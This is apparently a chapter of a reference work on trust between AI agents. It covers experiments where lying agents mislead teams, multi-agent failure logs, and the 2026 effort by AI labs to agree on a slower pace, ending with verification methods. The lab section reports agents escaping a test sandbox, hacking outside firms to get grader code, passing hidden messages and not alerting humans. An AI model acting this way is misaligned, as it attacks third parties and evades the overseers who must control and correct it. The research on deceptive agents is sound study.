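Agents can accept false reports without any such order. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a design called a mixture of agents, in which several models answer a question and others build on their answers. Their version had two layers of three agents and a final agent, the aggregator, that wrote the answer the user sees. On a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 70B had a win rate of 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator. When the researchers told one of the six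 other agents to mislead, the aggregator's win rate fell to 37.9%, about the same as the model's win rate alone.

The damage was larger in a reading test where the aggregator couldn't see the story and its helper agents each saw only an excerpt. Mixtral-8x22B got 37.9% of the questions right by guessing without the story, 92.8% with honest helpers, and 44.3% when one helper lied. The aggregators would have done better to distrust the liar completely, since accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the model and the type of deception, when the researchers removed that helper and its excerpt from the final stage.

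The reading test also compared mistaken helpers with dishonest ones. A "promoter" was given a wrong answer, took it to be right, and argued for it. An "opposer" could also invent evidence and attack the correct answer. When every helper had the full story and Llama 3.1 70B was the aggregator, a single promoter lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4%, while a single opposer lowered it to 87.8%.

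These models date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar problem. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents each saw part of a story about people moving an object, and had to work out where the object ended up. Reconstructing the whole sequence required information from at least three agents. The researchers ran 120 stories on each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), first with honest agents and then with one agent lying. The liar was always a witness to the object's final location. It might invent a further move or present an old report as recent.

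A majority of the four agents other than the witness found the right location in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, and in 14.2% when the witness lied. Grok-4.5 had the best results when every agent was honest and the worst when the witness lied. The other agents adopted the witness's false testimony more readily than its true testimony in the honest runs, and they repeated the false testimony to each other. In a variant where the liar left after testifying, the honest agents kept spreading the lie.

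Part of this fall may come from losing a key witness, since the liar also withheld the truth. Only about half of the failed runs with a liar ended in a majority for the false location. In the other half, either the group reached no majority or most members said they didn't know, which may have been the most sensible answer available. Yan and colleagues also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the same models might be harder to fool if they reasoned at greater length.

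### What the failure logs record

Experiments that plant a lie can show whether agents believe it, but not how often false beliefs cause ordinary projects to fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known source on that question. The researchers began with more than 150 logs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems that write software, solve maths problems or operate apps. Experts read the logs without a preset list of failures, noted whatever went wrong, and grouped their notes into types.

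Three annotators then independently labelled the same five logs to test whether the types were clear. Their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions and labelled new logs until agreement reached 0.88. An automatic annotator that the team built on OpenAI's o1 reached an agreement of 0.77 with the experts.

The result was a list of 14 failure modes. The latest version of the study covers over 1,600 logs from seven systems, and Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists its figures:

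| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
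| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of failed runs. Two of the modes could plausibly reflect distrust, since an agent might ignore a report because it doubts the sender, or withhold information because it doubts what the recipient will do with it. Even if distrust caused every such case, it would account for less than 3% of the failures, compared with 17.3% for missing and incorrect checks.

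This does not settle how often distrust was involved, because the annotators recorded what agents did and not why. An agent that acts against its own reasoning or repeats a colleague's step might also doubt the colleague's work. The list has no entry for rejecting a true report, so annotators could have put such rejections under several other entries. Ignored messages were much more common among Khatua and colleagues' coding pairs, at 42%, but that is a share of failed runs rather than of failures. An agent can also ignore a partner without doubting it.

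Agents that trust each other can also fail to share information. Meiklejohn argues that the failures between agents are the hardest to fix because agents have a poor idea of what others need to know. An agent that doesn't realise its colleague lacks a password, for example, will not think to share it.

The shares count fatal and harmless mistakes equally. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) addresses this by looking for the same 14 failure modes in both failed and successful runs. Incorrect checking was the mode that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 83% and 43% with Kimi K2. There is also some evidence that better checks help. According to Meiklejohn, adding a check against the overall goal improved one of the systems in Cemri and colleagues' study by 15.6%.

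Debates among agents fail in a related way. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents had agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. They had kept to a mistaken view of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

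Across all the debates, agents who began in a correct minority failed to correct the majority in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. On ethics questions, they failed in 28.8% and succeeded in 1.9%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where criticism from other agents eliminated a correct minority view.

In a single debate, an agent can trust the others too much and abandon a right answer because they disagree, while the majority gives that agent's report too little weight, possibly because of distrust. When Pitre and colleagues let the agents look up documents, the failure rate on two sets of research questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, but enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Most of the models were small, and another language model did most of the labelling,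 although its labels matched human ones well.

Incident records from deployed agents would be better evidence than benchmarks if they showed what each agent believed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents. The catalogue covers problems such as runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries, which show little about whether the agents believed each other.

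### Agents that exchange messages but not understanding

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had almost no reason to distrust each other, since there were no liars and no conflicting interests. The data for a calculation was divided equally among 2 to 100 copies of the same model, which all had to report the same answer, such as the largest number in the whole set. The agents could choose whom to contact, and they often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, for example, 20 agents sent nearly all their messages to a single agent, which is the most efficient arrangement.

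Most agents still failed to reach the right answer. On average, 36.9% succeeded when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% on GPT-OSS-120B, and 8.2% on Qwen3-Next-80B. The difficulty of the tasks alone does not explain this. On the hardest third of the tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data for a two-agent task succeeded 80% of the time, but only 41% of agents succeeded when the data was split between two. With all the data for a fifty-agent task, a single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time, while the team of fifty never did.

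The researchers classified 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. The failures overlapped:

- In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 did so after contacting only 28.
- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, agents had all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case submitting 619 when the answer was 620.

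Distrust might explain some of the 90 runs without agreement, but in 67 of them, some agents had also submitted too early. In the other 23, agents waited long enough but still disagreed, and calculation errors could explain some of these. Weak skills and impatience were enough to cause most of the failures, with or without distrust.

In the maze experiment that opened this reference's discussion of grounding, Davidson and colleagues found that a pair's success can depend heavily on the first message. They scored each pair of agents by the fraction of the distance to the goal that its route covered, so a perfect score was 1. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened, it laid out its whole map, stated how it was numbering the squares and asked about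 the ones it couldn't see. When GPT-4.1-mini opened with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 adopted the same casual style and shared less.

The weaker model benefited even when o3 wrote one message and then dropped out, leaving two copies of GPT-4.1-mini to finish. Bringing o3 in later helped less. The two copies were presumably as trusting as before, but they now shared a way of describing the maze.

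One exchange in this study shows almost the opposite of distrust. In the conversation between two copies of grok-3 in which one agent read the other's coordinates backwards, the second agent wrongly reported a wall at a square that the first could see was open. The first agent trusted this report over its own observation. It replied that it accepted there was a wall there, "even though it appears as a path on mine," and apologised for having suggested the move.

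### Too little trust and badly placed trust

An agent trusts too little if it discounts reports that deserve belief, and it misplaces its trust if it relies on the wrong reports, however much it trusts overall. An agent can do both at once, as in the stag hunts with a liar, where agents kept acting on the liar's word for several rounds while losing confidence in honest partners.

Telling an agent to be more sceptical usually changes how much it believes without making it better at distinguishing true reports from false ones, so the instruction can either reduce or increase its mistakes. In a made-up example, an agent acts on 95% of the true reports it receives and 80% of the false ones. After a warning, those shares fall to 75% and 50%. The table shows its mistakes per 1,000 reports in two teams.

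| | True reports rejected | False reports accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of reports false, no warning | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| 10% of reports false, with warning | 225 | 50 | 275 |
| 50% of reports false, no warning | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 50% of reports false, with warning | 125 | 250 | 375 |

The warning more than doubles the mistakes in the mostly honest team and reduces them in the dishonest one. This fits the number game, in which a warning about liars made groups without any liars less likely to agree. But the warning would help even the mostly honest team if accepting a false report were ten times as harmful as rejecting a true one. An agent that could tell reports apart well enough to accept 95% of true ones but only 50% of false ones would do better in both teams, with 95 mistakes in the mostly honest team and 275 in the dishonest one.

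When Yan and colleagues added observers who had seen none of the events, the groups agreed on the false location less often but did not find the true one any more often. Someone with no evidence can question a story but can't supply the missing facts.

A filter that removes a liar's answers can also remove an honest dissenter's. Wolf and colleagues protected their reading test by sorting the helpers' answers into two groups by similarity and discarding the smaller group. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82%, because the liar was in the minority. But in the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the minority was sometimes right, and the same filter would have removed the correct answer. In Wolf and colleagues' test, telling the aggregator which group each answer belonged to and letting it decide raised accuracy only to 55%.

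Challenging particular claims seems to work better than doubting everybody. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let agents dispute each other's outputs and added an inspector to review and correct messages. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors caused by faulty agents. In one of Davidson and colleagues' mazes, Gemini 2.5 Flash objected that a square was a wall. Its partner, grok-3-mini, pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed the square as open. Gemini looked again and admitted that it had misread its own map, and the two moved on.

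Jia and colleagues similarly recommend that agents pause or flag the problem when an instruction contradicts itself or the evidence, and otherwise comply. A blanket order to be suspicious would be a poor substitute, because a model that follows "trust this agent unconditionally" literally may do the same with "trust nobody".

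## The 2026 record of AI companies trying to agree on a slower pace

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and should slow down. By the end of November, the companies had promised safety controls and outside checks but had not agreed on a slower pace. There was plenty of distrust between the companies and towards them, but other obstacles could have prevented an agreement even without it.

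### What the rivals thought of each other

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with his future Anthropic co-founders. By then he regarded Altman as two-faced, according to *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese account of reporting by The Atlantic. He had started noting occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Once he asked Altman which customers had approval to test GPT-3, an early language model, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. People who know both men told the magazine that each still despises the other.

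By early 2026 the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic was public. According to Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, Amodei likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He also called OpenAI "mendacious" in an internal message after it took on classified work for the Pentagon, which had just barred Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who later joined OpenAI, wrote at the time that the industry needed to "hang tough together" against state interference, but he feared this had become less likely, according to Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI*.

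OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's accounting overstated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters investigation published by Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief revenue officer also told staff that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. Both companies' figures could be right under their own conventions, like the coordinates that the two maze agents read differently.

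The most direct report that distrust hindered a slowdown also came from Reuters, in September. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which relayed the story, some employees at both labs wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but Altman and Amodei deeply mistrusted each other.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were apparently trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and OpenAI paused its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society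 time to prepare.

Three months earlier, Altman had described Anthropic's warning about Mythos as fear-based marketing. Evidence from his own company seems to have influenced him more than his rival's warning did, as O'Connor and Weatherall's model would predict. But Altman had other reasons to sound careful, since his company's software had just broken into two other firms.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but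 they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has a saved copy of the first day's list of signers. The list has 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the signers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement of support from OpenAI, which said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop the tools.

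A public list of signers comes close to creating common knowledge of a shared concern. But nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, and employees' signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

### What OpenAI had not disclosed

OpenAI asked two nonprofits, the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) summarises their findings and OpenAI's. Over several months, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents used at least one unknown software flaw to escape from environments meant to isolate them. The agents found a way to exchange messages, took on different roles and left information for later agents. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. The former OpenAI researcher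 Daniel Kokotajlo said he had expected the agents to be more selfish and to report each other, so more distrust among them might have helped in this case.

OpenAI initially indicated that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. The outside investigators found that the agents already knew how to cheat, and that most of the attackers were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them. OpenAI's own report showed that agents had also compromised part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI gave few details about this and did not involve outside investigators, although Kokotajlo and others thought it much more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

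Then another group of researchers found that a swarm of OpenAI agents, probably a separate one, had been escaping onto the internet since May. These agents had turned the comments on a German website into a message board. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to be aware of the activity and never disclosed it. The company didn't respond when NPR asked about it. It may have had no legal duty to report these incidents, because California requires companies to report "critical" AI incidents and NPR says that OpenAI's fell below the threshold.

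These findings raised doubts about honesty and competence. Alexander Meinke, head of research at the AI safety firm Apollo Research, said that the public relies on developers to investigate such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that "they are doing neither." The outside investigation also had weaknesses. OpenAI shared limited data, and the investigators called their own review brief. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied so heavily on AI to analyse the incident.

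### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Some of the agents in the incidents belonged to the same model family as GPT-6 Astra. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

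On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Many employees had apparently thought so for a long time. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, in messages quoted in a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. If he is right, thousands of people may have held a view without knowing how many others shared it, and Coxon's posts changed that within days. Coxon was optimistic about coordination and thought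 warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable.

The same week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Then, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought every lab should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

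His plan had three steps. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this step, and only this one, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward," according to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*. But they did not all mean the same thing by pacing:

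- Amodei wanted slower improvement in capabilities, with time for outsiders to confirm that each model was safe.
- Altman expected progress to stay rapid but to be slower than it could be, because safety work has costs.
- Hassabis connected the essay with his own proposal for a standards body.
- Musk reposted an interview in which he had proposed that rivals review each other's models before release. He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

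Musk's version could make it harder for labs to trust each other. If labs keep advancing but stop releasing models, each knows less about how far ahead the others are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, such hidden internal progress makes cheating on a slowdown profitable.

Outside that group, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a hoax.

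### Sincere, self-serving or staged

The best evidence that the warnings were sincere comes from a private chat, in which another Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues about Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." Someone who only wanted publicity would have no reason to say so privately. According to Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon also left before his stock options vested, which would be strange if the warnings were a publicity campaign.

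This is better evidence about employees than about their bosses. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes concentrating control of AI in a few hands, nevertheless said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Both could well be true, because an executive can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy.

The incidents matter more than anyone's motives, because sincere people can be wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, AI systems from several labs had attacked outside organisations on their own, and even Britain's AI Security Institute had accidentally launched an attack while testing a model.

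Sacks called the push for oversight "regulatory capture," meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that the labs can slow down without anyone's approval if they want to. Olson (2026) explains in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian lab Cohere, likewise objected to a few dominant companies from one country writing the rules for everybody. Amodei's essay gives this charge some support, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Avoiding that sacrifice is the point of acting together in a stag hunt, but a smaller competitor could see it as the aim of a cartel.

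Two facts fit this reading less well. First, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, although neither ran one of the two leading labs and freezing the labs' current ranking would have hurt them. Musk's support was not entirely independent, though, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres, and he didn't expect research to slow anyway. Second, as the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out, OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted regulation to shut out its rivals would have had less reason to fight audits, unless it wanted to design the rules itself. However, the same lobbying makes it harder to believe OpenAI when it says it wants oversight.

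Sacks is right that the labs are free to slow down, but he ignores what a lab would lose by slowing down alone. Still, his point is a fair challenge to people who put the risk of extinction above 10%. Vice President JD Vance made the same point more bluntly: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop."

Others saw the executives' warnings as marketing before a share offering. In mid-September, Anthropic was about to file for what could be the largest share offering ever, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. A warning that next year's models could seize the internet also signals to investors how powerful those models will be. But share prices around the world dipped after the executives' statements, and OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. OpenAI may have given up little by waiting. Only a month earlier, its finance chief had told staff that a listing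 could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

Some people suspected that the companies had staged the whole thing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the possibility that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, though he considers the question irrelevant. The suspicion is natural because only four days separated the resignation from Amodei's essay, and Altman agreed with the essay almost at once. Employees at several labs were organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners, but they were trying to put pressure on their employers, and Coxon accused both companies of recklessness. A simpler explanation for the speed is that many people already agreed and were waiting for somebody else to speak first.

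The companies' conduct gives enough reason to distrust them without any of these theories. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was incomplete, and the company apparently kept quiet about another incident. Even a completely honest lab has an interest in staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy of setting an example that other labs feel pressure to follow, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says this means Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, in return for safety practices that are still woefully inadequate.

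Listeners who distrust the labs for these reasons should be careful about whether they adjust the labs' claims about danger up or down. Someone who sees the warnings as marketing will conclude that the danger is smaller than the labs say. But a company that hides incidents makes its systems look safer than they are, so the danger may be larger. A company could do both if it likes to talk about dramatic future risks and prefers not to mention embarrassing failures. In that case, listeners should give its vague warnings less weight, but they shouldn't be reassured when it reports no incidents.

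### What went ahead anyway

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of protection that the signers promised: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee it all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

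Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also leaves each company a lot of freedom by not establishing a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, which may be why Zuckerberg could sign two weeks after opposing a coordinated slowdown. At the same event, Trump described AI as a contest with one winner and "probably" no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

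The table compares Amodei's September proposals with the position at the end of November.

| Proposal | Position by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the labs | Anthropic had started working with them, and OpenAI had promised to admit them |
| Common safety standards | The accord's signers had promised to meet and develop them |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No agreement, and Amodei was proposing legislation |
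| Coordination with China | The White House had taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents |

The labs made the most progress on the step each could take alone, and no progress on the step that would make a lab lose its position if its rivals didn't follow.

### Why no agreed slowdown followed

A case record can rule out some explanations, but it cannot show how much each obstacle contributed, because nobody can rerun September with a different antitrust law or better relations between the chief executives. The record shows the order of events and what people chose to say about them, and most of these people had shares to sell, regulators to satisfy or rivals to discredit.

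Among the leading labs, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said there was a danger. Personal distrust did not prevent all agreement, since Altman adopted Amodei's proposal for evaluators within hours. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions, agents who disagree about one matter come to ignore each other's evidence on another. That did not happen here, perhaps because OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen their own agents attack outsiders, so neither had to rely on the other's evidence of the danger.

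Unlike admitting evaluators, however, slowing down requires a lab to trust its rivals. Altman offered to slow down alongside other labs, which presumably means he would not do it without them. So distrust could still have blocked the one step that failed, as the Reuters report suggests, but several other explanations would also account for that failure.

Money is the most obvious obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic was preparing its share offering, and OpenAI needed capital to pay for computing power, with each new capability helping to justify the next round of funding. Reuters asked whether any of the labs could afford to be the first to slow down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. In Gan's model of three labs, this kind of financial reward is enough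 to keep the labs racing even if they predict each other perfectly. But OpenAI paused training in July, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause, at least one of a few weeks after a serious incident.

Antitrust law is a more specific obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by rivals to develop their products more slowly could look like collusion. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he argued for a waiver. Two people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a break. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Gomez opposed a waiver, arguing that a small group of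 commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

Amodei and Altman may both be right. A lab can do more safety work on its own without legal risk, but a joint limit on pace requires labs to make promises to each other and probably to share information about their progress. Wary rivals usually build trust in these same ways. The law can therefore have the same effect as distrust, by preventing labs that would gladly cooperate from assuring each other that they will.

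Government opposition probably made all of this harder. Trump rejected a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the industry could regulate itself and that rushed rules would lose the race to China. A waiver, law or treaty would need support from Washington. The opposition also fits the accord, in which companies promise many controls but no limit on speed. However, government opposition does not explain why no lab slowed down on its own.

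The government's main argument was another form of distrust. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the day Coxon resigned. Bessent was predicting what China would do, not doubting anything it had reported, and nobody had tested his prediction by offering China a deal. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts thought Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were unlikely to agree to a slowdown when they met later that month. Bessent also thought that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters," and anyone who believes that will want near certainty that China would comply before agreeing to slow down.

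There was distrust on the Chinese side as well. Amodei called for coordination and also supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so that China would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global rule-making. This resembles the spiral that Jervis described. But the newspaper was partly right, because the restrictions are meant to keep China behind, and more trust would not change that.

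These explanations would be easier to tell apart if one of the obstacles disappeared. If the labs got their waiver and still didn't agree on a pace, antitrust law could not have been the main reason. If evaluators could show each lab how fast the others were moving, and the labs raced anyway, money or competition with China would be a more likely cause than distrust between the labs.

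## Verification: checking a report instead of trusting its author

If the AI companies had agreed on a slower pace in September, each would still have needed to know whether the others were complying. They could have trusted each other's reports or verified them. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the word of whoever made it. A company that can verify a rival's report has less need to judge whether the rival is honest.

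### What makes a claim checkable

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) suggested that developers also make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments. They noted that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not on a manufacturer's publicity. They also asked whether a developer could verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage."

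The claim "We develop AI responsibly" can hardly be checked, because its author could reconcile it with almost anything an inspector found. Records or measurements could disprove a more specific claim, such as "The chips in this building trained no new models in November," but someone other than the claimant has to be able to get them. In *CooperBench*, anyone with access to the file could have checked in seconds whether there was a handler at line 50, as reported, but the partner who needed to know had no access.

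Brundage and colleagues wanted to make such evidence available through institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as records of how a developer built a system) and hardware (such as secure chips). They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified. A lab's promise to stop if a future model proves dangerous is probably one of them, since no evidence available today could show whether the lab will keep it.

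### How a good check can feed suspicion

Suppose 2% of reports are false, and a check catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 reports, the check would on average flag 18 of the 20 false ones and 49 of the 980 true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True reports | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

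Only 18 of the 67 flagged reports, or 27%, are false. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(false | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.27

The check is still useful, because a report that passes is 99.8% likely to be true, up from 98%. But if people treated a flag as proof, they would accuse 49 honest senders while catching 18 dishonest or mistaken ones. The honest senders would have good reason to resent it, and a real cheat could cite the false alarms in its defence. In a group where nearly everyone is honest, an imperfect check can therefore start the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

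Catching more of the false reports barely helps, because even if the check caught all of them, only 29% of flagged reports would be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 79%. Alternatively, a second check of the flagged reports, with the original error rates, would raise it to 87%, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. The parties could also agree in advance that a flag leads to a closer look rather than a penalty.

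### Checking another agent's report

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six ways agents from different organisations can decide whom to trust. An agent can rely on another agent's description of itself (which they call a claim), a signed credential (a brief), cryptographic or hardware evidence (a proof), a deposit that the other agent loses if it misbehaves (a stake), ratings from earlier partners (reputation), or technical limits on what the other agent can do (constraint). Google's Agent2Agent protocol mainly uses self-descriptions and constraints. Each agent publishes a card listing its skills, but the protocol itself doesn't check whether the card is accurate.

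Suppose an agent reports that the cheapest flight to Rome costs $300. The table shows what four kinds of check would establish about this report.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key sent this message, and nobody has altered it | Whether the message is true |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A stated program produced this answer from a stated input | Whether the input included every flight |
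| Re-running the computation | The same, apart from small rounding differences | The same |
| Hardware attestation | A particular program was loaded into a genuine secure chip | Whether the program is any good, and whether somebody has broken into the chip |

A sender makes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This stops other agents from impersonating the sender, but it doesn't show that the sender deserves trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard launched in January 2026, gives agents identities on a public blockchain and is meant for tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains by mid-May. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed at least one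 service.

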